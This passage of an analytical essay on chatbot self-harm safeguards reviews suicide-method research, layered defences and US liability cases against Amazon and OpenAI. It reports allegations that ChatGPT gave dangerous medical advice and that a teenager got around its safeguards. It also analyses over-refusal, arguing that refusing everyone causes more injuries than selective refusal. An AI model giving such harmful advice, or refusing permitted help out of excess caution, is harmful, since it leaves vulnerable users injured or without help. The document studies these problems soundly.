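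Larger changes are easier to detect. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) covers three periods when a new method became popular, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan, with separate figures for men and women. In five of the six groups, the overall suicide rate rose by 23% to 71%. The exception was women in England and Wales in the later period, whose rate fell by 46%. If people had only been switching methods, the overall rate would not have risen. In Taiwan, however, the rate had already been rising for seven years before the new method appeared, and the country was in a recession.

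Thomas and her co-authors also estimated that the new methods caused between 205 and 312 additional deaths a year, depending on the period. They assumed that 30% of the people who died by these methods would otherwise have lived, a figure they took from the fall in suicides after one of the methods became unavailable in England and Wales. The worked example uses the same 30% for refusals, which may be too high. A method spreads both because people read about it and because they can get what it requires, and a chatbot's refusal affects only what they read.

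Research on news reports comes closer to isolating the effect of information. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared suicide rates before and after media coverage. Suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after reports of a celebrity's suicide. When reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. General reporting on suicide had no clear effect.

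The 13% rise matters because people switching between methods can't explain it. But a celebrity's death also brings grief, repeated coverage and a person to identify with, so the method is only one possible influence. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also left out studies of new methods and online searching, the two subjects most relevant to chatbots. Earlier research suggested that reports matter more when the method is new than when everybody already knows of it, an idea that Cheng, Chen and Yip (2017) set out to test in Hong Kong in *Media effects on suicide methods*. If this is right, a refusal does the most good when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

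If publishing details of suicide methods leads to deaths, persuading journalists to leave them out should prevent some. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of what happened after countries issued reporting guidelines. News reports became 33% more likely to follow the advice not to describe the method. Only three studies looked at deaths. Their combined estimate is a 3% fall in suicides, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Austria had the largest reduction, and the effect there was clearest in regions where journalists had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines.

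People can look for details themselves online. Bojanić, Turnbull and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide-related internet use among mental health patients who died by suicide*, asked UK clinicians about these patients. Among the 9,875 whose clinicians had an answer, 759 (8%) had used the internet in connection with their suicidal feelings, and 523 of those had looked up methods. The true share is probably higher, since clinicians often don't know what a patient reads at home. The patients who had gone online tended to die by different methods from those who had not. But everyone in the study had died, so it can't show whether going online made death more likely.

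Living patients describe a more mixed experience. *Exploring Suicide-Related Internet Use Among Suicidal Mental Health Patients* (Bojanić, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) anonymously surveyed 523 adults who had used the internet for suicide-related reasons. About 61% had looked for methods and 57% for help, and many had done both. On average they rated their internet use as neither harmful nor helpful, although those who had looked for methods rated it somewhat more harmful. Most had seen a suicide prevention message while searching, and 45% of those who saw one had interacted with it. A chatbot that refuses and ends the conversation as soon as someone asks about methods would therefore turn away many people who are also looking for help.

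Studies that compare search traffic with deaths can't establish whether online information about methods leads to suicides. Paul, Mergl and Hegerl (2017), in *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet negatively impacted suicide rates?*, found that German deaths from one group of methods nearly tripled between 2007 and 2015, while searches for a related term also rose. But searches for "depression" tracked the deaths about as closely, and searches for suicide methods in general tended to fall as the deaths rose. With only nine yearly figures, any two rising trends will look related, and the researchers rule out a causal reading. *Modest google trends associations with mental health patient and general population deaths*, a 2026 study, found only weak links between searches and suicides.

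Information about methods probably affects which method people choose, and sometimes how many people die. For deliberate self-harm, 30% is a reasonable upper guess for *e* when the detail is hard to find, but it could be close to zero when a web search gives the same answer. Chatbots may have a larger effect than books because they can adapt an answer to the person and keep talking for hours.

None of this research covers mistakes like the one in Seattle, which a safeguard that withholds facts can do little to prevent.

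### What nobody has measured for chatbots

Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reviewed the research on how chatbots respond to people under 18 and to suicidal users in general. They found no study that followed young users over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk, or whether they sought help or got treatment. Nearly all the evidence comes from testing chatbots with messages written by researchers, usually one at a time. Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, an American service that offers human support by text, so they have a stake in the comparison with chatbots. They acknowledge that the evidence for human services is also thin. Texting with a counsellor reduces distress in the short term, but it is unclear whether it reduces suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

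The tests give some idea of *c*. In one study that Zuromski and colleagues describe, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time when a message only hinted at suicidal feelings. In another, many models lost track of an earlier statement of risk once the user reframed the question. Models therefore probably recognize risk less reliably in real conversations than in tests with explicit messages, although newer models have improved.

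The tests are much less informative about *e*. Researchers often count a reply as good if it includes a crisis line, but in one set of interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots during a crisis, none reported ringing a line the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Unlike most tests, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined the reply after a user had turned help down. The researchers held 150 conversations with each chatbot and checked, among other things, whether it dropped the subject of outside help or offered itself as a substitute. They didn't grade the replies as right or wrong, because no agreed standard exists. Since no real person was in danger, the study can't show which reply would have kept someone safe.

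Known cases can't fill the gap. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, published in March 2026, found 71 news articles describing 36 separate cases of alleged harm. The articles were rarely backed by verified clinical records. Reporters also have no way to find the people whom a chatbot talked out of something dangerous, so even a complete list of injuries would leave out the harm that chatbots prevented.

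AI developers could measure some of this. When a developer is unsure which of two cautious replies is better, it could show each to a random half of the people who ask, then ask them the next day what they did. People in the worst trouble might not answer, and a trial involving suicidal users would need independent ethical review and staff ready to respond. Trials would be easier to run for questions about painkillers and supplements. A developer would learn whether people had read the label, rung a pharmacist or taken more than they should, which is far more useful than how often its model refused.

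### Combining safeguards

Each measure in the worked example prevents fewer than a third of the 100 injuries. Engineers face the same problem with aircraft and chemical plants, and they use layered defence, which means several safeguards in a row, so that a failure in one doesn't lead straight to an accident. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare this tradition with how AI developers test their models. They stress that the layers should differ, because identical layers tend to fail together.

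In the example, selective refusal averts 18% of the injuries and the purchase limit about 16%. Suppose the two are independent, so that a person who gets past the model is neither more nor less likely than anyone else to get past the limit. Together they avert

1 − (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.162) ≈ 0.31

or about 31 of the 100 injuries. The total is less than 18 plus 16 because a few people would have been stopped twice. If both measures stop the same people, the total is only 18 and the purchase limit adds nothing for anyone who asked the chatbot. If they stop entirely different people, it is 34.

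How much the two overlap depends on how each one works. A model and a till limit combine well because the model looks for worrying words while the till counts packets, so the limit could stop someone who said nothing alarming. A chatbot would combine poorly with a pharmacy's online assistant built on the same model, because both would probably miss the same hints. McDermid and colleagues call this a common mode failure and point out that even two different AI models are likely to share weaknesses if they learned from the same data.

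A single cause can also defeat layers that work in different ways. If the man in Seattle had been sure that chloride was the danger, that belief could have led him to disregard a vague answer from a chatbot, a notice on a web page and the label on the packet.

Each added measure also has fewer injuries left to prevent. After selective refusal, 82 injuries remain, so an independent purchase limit averts 13 instead of the 16 it would avert alone, but it inconveniences just as many shoppers. A harmful measure also remains harmful when combined with others. Adding a refusal for everyone to the purchase limit would raise the number of injuries averted from 16 to 41, but the refusal would still cause 50 injuries.

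### When each party relies on the others

A well-known weakness of layered defence is that people check less carefully when they know somebody else is also checking. A developer may leave a doubtful question to the pharmacist, and the pharmacist may assume that a customer who has consulted a chatbot has already heard the warnings. Viscusi similarly argued that safety caps make parents less careful with medicines.

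The loss can be larger than it looks. Suppose the developer and the shop each become half as effective because they trust the other. The model now averts 9% of the injuries and the limit about 8%, and together they avert

1 − (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.081) ≈ 0.16

or 16 injuries. The model alone would have averted 18 if its developer had kept up the original effort.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a related problem in a mathematical model where one company builds a general AI system and specialists adapt it for particular uses. In one version with three specialists, a weak safety rule that applied only to the specialists made the product less safe in two of the three fields than no rule did. Presumably the developer could spend less on safety because the specialists had to spend more. A rule that covered both the developer and the specialists avoided the problem.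 The parallel with shops is loose, since a pharmacist isn't adapting OpenAI's product or sharing its revenue. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that developers would carry on as before if new duties fell on shops alone.

Telling each party to assume that nobody else will act leads it to refuse too many requests. A developer who believes that every missed case will end in an injury will broaden the restrictions until they block a great many people who only want to treat a toothache. Anthropic tells Claude that it isn't the last line of defence partly to avoid this.

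The worked example suggests that both worries can lead to overreaction. With the purchase limit already in place, selective refusal prevents 15 additional injuries, compared with 18 without the limit, so the limit is a poor reason for the developer to do much less. If there is no shop, extending the refusal to everyone prevents 12 more injuries but causes about 49 more. Being the last safeguard justifies working harder to recognise danger and asking more questions, but it doesn't make refusing everyone any safer.

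A developer can reasonably rely on shops and pharmacists to prevent some self-harm, in proportion to how much they actually prevent. They usually prevent less than the rules require, as the test purchases in Dublin's pharmacies showed.

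## Who owes the duty of care: economics and law

When a model, a shop and a pharmacist all fail to prevent an injury, a court may have to decide who pays for it. That decision also affects later cases, because a company that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it. In the United States, most of these claims fall under tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation from those who wronged them.

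### The cheapest cost avoider and the Hand formula

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability rules should minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The cheapest cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. If that party has to pay for the injuries, it will prevent the ones that cost less to prevent than to compensate, so a court doesn't have to work out which precautions are worthwhile.

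Judge Learned Hand had earlier proposed a test for a single precaution. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away, and sank. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists compare the burden with the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

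Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 20,000 orders for a hazardous chemical ends in the buyer's death, that we value the loss at $10 million, and that checking whether the buyer is a business would prevent a quarter of the deaths. The check saves

0.25 × (1 ÷ 20,000) × $10,000,000 = $125

per order. If it costs $5, the seller should do it. For a product that leads to one death in 100 million orders, the same check would save 2.5 cents and wouldn't be worth the trouble.

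### Why one party may not be enough

Calabresi's idea works best when one party can take nearly all the useful precautions. Suppose a risky purchase has an expected injury cost of $100. A developer can halve the risk with a warning that costs $10, and a shop can halve the remaining risk with a question that costs $15.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected injury cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
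| Nobody | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Developer only | $10 | $50 | $60 |
| Shop only | $15 | $50 | $65 |
| Both | $25 | $25 | $50 |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider. But if it pays for every injury, the shop has no financial reason to ask its question, and the total stays at $60. The developer could in theory pay the shop to ask, but OpenAI has no dealings with most of the shops its users visit.

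A negligence rule can do better because it applies Hand's test to each party, assuming that the other is also careful. The developer's $10 warning and the shop's $15 question each save $25 even when the other is in place, so both parties should act. If the question cost $30, it would fail the test and only the developer should act. Courts rarely have figures this good, and may judge a precaution by the one case in which it would have helped.

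The man in Seattle couldn't avoid a danger he didn't know about, even though the user often looks like the cheapest cost avoider because reading a label takes seconds. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. That may well be the user if they are an informed adult taking a risk, but not if they are a child, in crisis or making an honest mistake.

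Changing a model's answers costs a developer little per user, but the burden of precaution, *B*, also has to include the injuries that refusals cause. A marketplace can cheaply restrict a product that has few household uses. A pharmacist's time is expensive, so conversations are most worthwhile with customers whose records or purchases already suggest a problem.

The tort scholar Catherine Sharkey applies Calabresi's test to companies such as Amazon in *Products Liability in the Digital Age* (2022) and concludes that online platforms can be the cheapest cost avoiders. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she uses medical products as a model for AI, because lawsuits over them can bring out information that regulators then use. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should judge the companies behind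 AI systems by objective standards such as reasonable care, since the systems have no intentions. Such standards would suit non-malicious self-harm, where nobody at the company wanted the user to get hurt.

### Scott v. Amazon

Four people aged between 17 and 27 died by suicide in 2020 and 2021 using a chemical they had bought on Amazon. Their families allege that Amazon kept selling the chemical to individuals without checking their age, even though bereaved parents had been warning the company since 2018. They also say that Amazon recommended related products that could assist a suicide, removed reviews in which relatives warned other customers, and cropped a photograph so that shoppers couldn't see the warnings on the bottle. (Anyone in the United States with suicidal thoughts can call or text 988.)

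Amazon asked the courts to dismiss the claims. Its best argument was that suicide is a superseding cause, a later act that ends an earlier party's responsibility for the result. Washington's courts had followed a version of this rule since 1930, when the widow of a man injured by a taxi sued over his later suicide. She lost because she couldn't show that he had acted in delirium or on an uncontrollable impulse caused by his injuries. The state's Court of Appeals relied on that case to rule for Amazon in 2024. According to the law firm Dechert, both the Court of Appeals and a federal court that ruled for Amazon in 2023 also agreed that a seller need not warn of a known or obvious danger.

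On 19 February 2026 the Washington Supreme Court unanimously revived the families' claims against Amazon in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*. Whitener (2026) wrote that the 1930 rule did not control the case and that suicide was not automatically a superseding cause. She compared the claims with a 1971 case about a hospital that already knew a patient was at risk, as the families allege Amazon knew about the danger before it sold the chemical. The court also held that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable consequences of the sale.

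At this stage the judges had to assume that the families' allegations were true, so they didn't decide whether Amazon had done anything wrong. Whitener left a jury to decide whether suicide was a foreseeable result of these sales. The families will also have to prove that Amazon was careless and that its carelessness caused the deaths. Amazon can still argue that the buyers misused the product or were partly at fault.

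Amazon objected that there was no principled way to decide how much misuse should oblige a shop to stop selling a product, and that retailers might become liable after hearing of a single case. Whitener replied that Amazon was overstating the effect of refusing to dismiss the claims. The Hand formula suggests a fuller answer, because each credible report of a death raises a careful seller's estimate of *P*. In the invented example, a $5 check becomes worthwhile once more than one order in 500,000 ends in a death. One report about a kitchen knife would hardly change the estimate, but several about a chemical with few household uses could change it a lot.

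Two justices wrote separately. Justice Steven González thought recommending these products together was no different from putting them side by side on a shelf, and that a jury could find it reckless or even intentional. Justice Mungia would have abolished the old rule because, in his view, people who take their own lives act under overwhelming pain and not voluntarily in the legal sense. He would have required sellers of such a product to avoid assisting its misuse, take reasonable steps to prevent it, and warn buyers of the consequences.

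Reed Smith's *Scott If That Isn't Superseding Cause Then We Don't Know What Is* takes the opposing view, stressing that the buyers researched and planned what they did. One had the chemical at home for more than two months. But planning doesn't prove a settled wish to die. According to the families, all four sought help or otherwise showed afterwards that they wanted to survive. A seller's decision can also affect how a short crisis ends, even if the buyer's act was deliberate.

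The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a privacy group that supported the families, argued that Amazon's extensive data about its customers undermined its claim that it did not know what they were likely to do. This argument is reasonable for patterns across thousands of orders but much less convincing for a single customer's state of mind. A duty to infer someone's state of mind from shopping records would also create its own privacy problem.

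### Rulings since February

On 12 March, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived similar claims by two other families in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026). The judges held that Washington law lets families sue a product's seller for negligence without showing that the product was defective. They also left a jury to decide whether better warnings would have changed one buyer's actions. The decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts. The families didn't contest an earlier ruling that Section 230, a federal law protecting websites from liability over other people's posts, blocks their claim about deleted reviews.

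After the Washington Supreme Court's ruling, the case went back to a trial court in King County. By February, 28 families had brought at least 10 lawsuits over the chemical, according to Halverson (2026) in *The Seattle Times*. Amazon, which disagreed with the ruling, had limited sales to business customers in 2022 and tightened the restriction in November 2025. A Washington law passed in 2025 also restricts sales to verified businesses. The companies and legislators therefore acted without a verdict, but too late for these families.

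Other states may not follow Washington. In December 2026, Fisher (2026) reported in *Legal Newsline* that people in Alabama can't sue a former seller of the same chemical over the suicides of people who used it. A few weeks earlier, the Alabama Supreme Court had upheld a $900,000 verdict against Walmart for selling alcohol to someone underage before a fatal crash (Blevins, 2026, *Alabama Supreme Court upholds $900,000 verdict against Walmart*). Legislators had already banned such sales, so the court had a definite rule to apply. A jury deciding whether a chemical seller took reasonable care has to work out, after someone has died, what precautions the seller should have taken.

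Sellers of less regulated products have also won. In May 2026 Georgia's Court of Appeals held that the seller of a herbal product wasn't liable for a 27-year-old's death. The seller's lawyers, Barnes & Thornburg, quote the court's finding that their client was not the manufacturer. The distinction between sellers and manufacturers is old, but it can leave a family without a legal remedy if the manufacturer is abroad or hard to identify and the shop is the only company they can realistically sue.

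Federal approval of a label can also protect a manufacturer. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court sided with Monsanto in a weedkiller case over whether federal law on pesticide labels overrides claims under state law that a company should have given a stronger warning (Johnson, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*). No federal agency approves the wording of a chatbot's answers, so AI developers can't rely on the same argument.

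### A book, a product or professional advice

In the 1980s, two mushroom pickers used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued G.P. Putnam's Sons, the British book's American distributor. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Putnam. The court held that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The judges worried that liability would deter people from publishing on useful subjects.

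*Winter* could help an AI developer in a case like the one in Seattle. If the man asked a general question and got a correct answer about chemistry, he could have made the same mistake after reading an encyclopedia. A developer could not check every answer in advance, just as a publisher would struggle to check every fact in its books.

But Putnam distributed somebody else's work, whereas OpenAI trained, and can change, the model that generates ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT can also prompt users to describe the mushroom they picked, which a book can't do. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no human is trying to communicate the particular content of a model's output. One could reply that readers have an interest in receiving information regardless of who or what wrote it, and that court penalties for inaccurate answers could still discourage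 useful ones.

In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit allowed for an exception. Other courts had treated charts for pilots as products, and the Ninth Circuit compared such charts to a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. Whether software counts as a product matters because strict product liability lets someone win by proving that a product was defective and caused an injury, without proving that the company was careless.

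On 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a mother's claim over the suicide of her 14-year-old, who had used Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters. The company had argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the ruling as part of a trend towards judging software by what it does and how companies design it.

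The judge in *Garcia* treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This helps plaintiffs who sue over features such as memory and age checks, or over the app's failure to end a dangerous conversation. It helps less when the alleged defect is one wrong sentence about salt, because that defect lies in what the sentence says.

Not every court agrees that digital services are products. A California state court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but let young users sue the companies for negligence. It found that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred that claim. A chatbot company may therefore have to show that it was careful even if it is not treated as a manufacturer.

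The comparison with professional advice is strongest when a conversation resembles a consultation. ChatGPT can ask about symptoms, remember a user's medical history and recommend what to do next. A doctor who did this would have to meet the standard of a reasonably competent doctor. But a chatbot can't examine anyone or order a test, and its developer hasn't agreed to take the user as a patient. If every answer about a cough had to meet medical standards, developers might stop their chatbots from answering, even for people who can't afford a doctor.

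Ordinary negligence seems the fairest approach to most of these cases, because a court can ask what a careful developer would have done with the information it had. A developer would face little liability if its model answered a harmless-looking chemistry question, and more if the model gave months of advice to somebody who had described a serious illness. But a family would need the developer's records to prove carelessness, a burden that strict liability reduces.

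### When a doctor receives the warning

Normally a manufacturer has to warn the people who use its product. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription medicine can usually satisfy this duty by warning the prescribing doctor. The doctor knows the patient, can weigh the drug's risks against its benefits, and can explain them in language the patient understands. If the manufacturer has adequately warned the doctor, a patient who gets no explanation may have a claim against the doctor but not the manufacturer.

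Courts have made exceptions where this reasoning doesn't hold. Some required direct warnings for mass vaccinations, where patients might never speak to a doctor individually. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court held that a manufacturer that advertised its product directly to patients could not rely entirely on doctors to warn them.

An AI company could reasonably make a similar argument about a tool it sells to hospitals. If the company explains the tool's known errors and a doctor can check each suggestion, the doctor is a real intermediary. A person at home asking ChatGPT about medicines has no such intermediary. OpenAI's advice to consult a professional doesn't create one, because no professional has received a warning or agreed to pass it on. Bowen Wan allegedly kept her plan secret, so her doctor could hardly have corrected it.

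The doctrine also fits poorly when software replaces the doctor. If Doctronic's AI eventually renews prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's review, the pharmacist will have much less information than the doctrine assumes a doctor has. The FDA also now allows some nonprescription medicines to be sold only after the buyer completes a questionnaire. The manufacturer designs this check, so it would be odd for it to treat its own software as an independent expert.

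### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their first amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, claims defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, and also brings a claim under California's unfair competition law. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents point out that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but didn't use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. That is good evidence that blocking was technically possible. But unlike refusing a request for song lyrics, which carries little risk, ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager could make things worse.

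In its November 2025 reply, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It said he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. These points matter, but a jury might ask whether a company can foresee that teenagers will ignore its terms. The number of referrals also doesn't show what else ChatGPT told him.

Sam Nelson's parents make nine claims, including negligence through the unauthorised practice of medicine and a separate claim against Sam Altman personally. They also rely on a California law, in force since January 2026, which PPC Land explains bars a company from arguing in its defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Wan's parents also allege that ChatGPT was practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The unlicensed-practice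 claim avoids some of the argument over whether software is a product. But medical licensing rules were written for people, and a court may not accept that a company breaks them whenever its chatbot discusses treatment in detail.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. Their complaints mention dangerous medical advice and conversations about suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

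| Claim | What the claimant has to show | An answer open to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT is a product, and a defect in it caused the injury | It is a service or a form of speech |
| Failure to warn | A better warning would probably have changed what happened | The user already knew the danger |
| Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care | Nobody could have foreseen the harm |
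| Practising medicine without a licence | ChatGPT's answers amounted to treatment | It offers information, not medical care |
| Misleading the public | OpenAI exaggerated how safe ChatGPT was | What it said was accurate |

An advantage of the states' approach is that they may not have to prove that a particular answer caused a particular death. But a case about misleading statements could end with OpenAI describing its product more honestly and changing it very little.

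OpenAI has used related defences in suits over violence against other people. It told a federal court in Florida that it couldn't have known what the gunman in a university shooting was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. The argument that harm was unforeseeable is weaker for self-harm when users have described their own plans and symptoms.

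An August 2026 ruling by the California Supreme Court may help developers in a narrower way. The court held that a drug company isn't negligent merely because it failed to release a safer medicine to replace one that wasn't defective, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Gilead Sciences, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2026). OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to release a safer model sooner. But the families say the model they blame was defective, and in Wan's case OpenAI was already offering newer models while it kept the old one available.

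Few of the rulings so far address these questions. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy, 2026), a California judge ordered on 3 February that cases against OpenAI be coordinated. There were twelve, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The motion that led to the order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describes eight of them. Five of those concern deaths, and two concern minors. Coordination saves the courts from hearing the same arguments repeatedly, but it doesn't decide whether OpenAI is liable.

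In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had wanted the case to give way to related state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The newsletter writer scenarica notes in *The Warning Label* that *Garcia* settled before an appeal court could review it. The decision to treat a chatbot as a product therefore remains one trial judge's view. Tech Justice Law, which represents several families, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

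### Duties written for chatbots and for sellers

Legislators can impose a duty before anyone is hurt. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes some bots, including those used only for customer service. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may fall within the definition because many people use it for company.

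An operator must have and publish a procedure to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including a way to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must tell users they are talking to AI if they might otherwise think they are talking to a person. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators will report each year how many crisis referrals they have made. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

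New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Operators of AI companions must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Seller laws are usually narrower than chatbot laws, and compliance is easier to check. Washington's 2025 law restricts who may buy a specific product. An inspector can test a shop by trying to place an order, as researchers did with paracetamol in Dublin. A chatbot operator can publish a sensible procedure that works badly ten hours into a conversation. The number of referrals doesn't measure whether anyone got help, and it would be high for a chatbot that sent every worried user to a crisis line.

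The two kinds of law also cover different people. Sales restrictions protect people who have never used a chatbot, while SB 243 can protect people who aren't buying anything. Neither would have done much for the man in Seattle, because his question presumably had nothing to do with suicide and the product Washington later restricted wasn't bromide. Legislators have concentrated on suicide because the cases are terrible and the warning signs are sometimes visible. They have mostly left honest mistakes about food and medicine to the courts.

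### Whether liability would lead to over-refusal

People hurt after following a chatbot's answer can show a court what it told them. People hurt because it refused to answer will find it much harder to sue, since American law rarely requires a stranger to help. The invented painkiller example shows how this could distort a developer's choice between answering and refusing if the developer has to pay for every injury that follows an answer but for none that follows a refusal.

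| Policy | Total injuries | Injuries the developer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 100 | 100 |
| Refuse only on signs of risk | 83 | 40 |
| Refuse everyone | 120 | 0 |

Selective refusal leaves the fewest people injured, and the 40 cases are those the selective model failed to recognise. A developer that cared only about legal costs would instead refuse everyone, because that policy costs it nothing in court, even though it results in the most injuries.

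The law is more balanced than that. Under negligence, a developer with a reasonable detection system might owe damages for few or none of the 40 cases it missed. Companies also have a commercial reason to answer, because customers leave a chatbot that keeps refusing. But a jury sees a grieving family and an alarming transcript, and none of the people whom similar answers helped. Company lawyers know this and may recommend more caution than the law requires.

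Research on doctors offers some evidence of how professionals react to legal liability. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996) studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that had directly limited malpractice liability, hospital spending fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Legal pressure had apparently been causing treatment that did patients little good. AI developers worried about liability can also protect themselves in ways that leave others worse off, but the comparison is imperfect. A worried doctor tends to do more, often for extra payment, while a worried developer would probably make its model say less.

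Courts could reduce the problem by judging refusals as carefully as answers. A developer should rarely be liable when its model gives an accurate dose limit from a packet and suggests ringing a pharmacist, even if the user later takes too much. Legislators could explicitly protect such answers. They could also require every refusal about a possible poisoning to include the number of a poison line, which would be cheap to provide and easy to test.

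The states' cases over misleading statements create less pressure to refuse, since OpenAI could respond by describing ChatGPT's limits accurately. Sam Nelson's parents create far more pressure by demanding refusals on all illicit drugs. *Scott* falls in between. Applied to chatbots, its reasoning would require developers to take reasonable steps against a known danger, and for many questions giving a partial answer would be more reasonable than refusing.

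Liability based on knowledge could also lead developers to think they are safer keeping fewer records or not studying how people use their models, since the case against Amazon depends heavily on what the company had learned from customers. Courts can discourage this by considering what a careful company would have found out, as well as what the company actually knew. A developer that looks for dangerous patterns and acts on them should then be in a better legal position than one that never looked.
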